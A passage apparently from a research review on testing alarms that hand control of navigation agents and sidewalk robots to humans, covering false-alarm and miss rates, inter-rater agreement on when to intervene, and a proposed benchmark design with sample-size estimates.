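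*MOON* gives the most nearly complete count of a trigger's errors. Its alarm is meant to detect when a simulated agent following written directions has left its route. On the R2R-CE benchmark, the alarm went off in 152 of the 1,173 runs that would have succeeded anyway, or 13.0 percent, against a target of 10 percent. It never went off in 43.7 percent of failed runs. Half the alarms came more than 13 steps after the agent had left the route. On the longer routes of RxR-CE, the false-alarm rate was 8.0 percent and the typical delay was 21 steps.

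The paper also compares its alarm with random alarms, which the test of AVERT-VLN did not do. On R2R-CE, 71 percent of the runs that set off the alarm would have failed. With random alarms the share was 37 percent, about the same as the failure rate of all runs, so the alarm predicts failure better than chance.

The alarm can also do harm, because the agent responds to it by clearing its memory and trying to recover. This saved 43.7 percent of the alarmed runs that would have failed, but it made 44.7 percent of those that would have succeeded fail. The agent still did better overall because most of the alarms were correct. A human who takes over would probably make fewer good runs fail, but the experiment shows why a test should measure what happens after a false alarm. *MOON* does not test for collisions or use human judgments.

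### How well people agree

Testing compliance requires people to decide when a takeover was necessary, and they may not agree. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026) studied this with a software agent fixing a bug. Three people read the same instructions and marked which of the agent's 56 actions called for an intervention. They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was marked by all three.

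Simple percentages can hide such disagreement. The two people who agreed best gave the same answer for 48 of the 56 actions, or 86 percent, mostly because both left the action unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person marks an action. With $p_o$ = 0.86 and $p_e$ = 0.78, $\kappa$ is 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A similar measure for all three people was 0.05. If people disagree this much about a robot, a trigger that matches one person perfectly will match another poorly.

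Agreement was much higher in *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), where two people judged whether each of 60 runs by language-model agents needed an intervention and reached a kappa of 0.97. One of them also agreed with a set of written rules, with a kappa of 0.90. The people in Modgil's study had to pick out the exact action, which is probably harder, and that result comes from a single run. Both studies concern software, so agreement about sidewalk robots remains to be measured.

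*CANINE* (2026) used more relevant material, images from videos of a robot guide dog, but did not ask whether anyone should take over. Two people described the images, and judges compared their descriptions with a VLM's. Each person described a different set of 50 images, so their agreement cannot be measured.

### The missing test

Xu and colleagues used the nearest existing design, in which experts rated three paths per driving scene. At least one path in each scene had to score above 6 out of 10, but a takeover trigger has to evaluate the one path the policy proposes, even when that path is bad.

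A test for a sidewalk robot could adapt this design:

1. Drive the robot with the policy and save every predicted path, the camera images and the instruction in force at that moment.
2. Select moments at random from ordinary trips, then add rare ones, such as blocked sidewalks and ambiguous corners.
3. Show each moment to at least five people, with the preceding few seconds of video but nothing that happened afterwards.
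4. Ask them separately whether the path is safe and whether it follows the instruction.
5. Run each trigger on the same moments, and count its false alarms and misses.

People judge the path against the instruction, so the test doesn't need a recorded human path, which doesn't exist on a live street. Hiding the later video also keeps them from blaming the policy for not accounting for a child who had not yet appeared.

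People may misjudge whether a path clips a bicycle wheel by 5 centimeters. For stationary obstacles, a lidar on the test robot could measure the clearance, even if the deployed robot has only a camera. Human judgment matters more for assessing instruction compliance and the risk of hitting moving people. If the judges split three to two, researchers should report that moment separately instead of treating the majority as right.

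Testers have to add rare moments deliberately because random sampling would find too few. Xu and colleagues searched about 6.4 million miles of driving for their dataset and kept 0.03 percent. But alarms look more reliable on a test set full of difficult moments than they would be on the street, as AVERT-VLN's results showed, so estimating false alarms per hour requires a random sample.

The test would also have to be fairly large. If a trigger catches all of $n$ dangerous moments, its true miss rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95 percent confidence. To show that a trigger misses fewer than 5 percent, the test would need about 60 separate dangerous moments without a miss. If AURA needs an intervention every 59 meters, about 3.5 kilometers of driving would provide 60 interventions, though not all of them would be dangerous. The same rule applies to false alarms, so a trigger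 that raised none during the 37 minutes of AURA's street trial could still average almost five an hour.

Labeled moments can be used to check whether a trigger is right, but not whether the alert comes early enough to help. A simulator could test this by running each dangerous moment twice from the same starting point, once with the policy still driving and once with a human taking over after a realistic delay, such as four seconds. The alert was useful if the policy crashes and the human does not. If both crash, the alert came too late, and if neither does, it was probably a false alarm.
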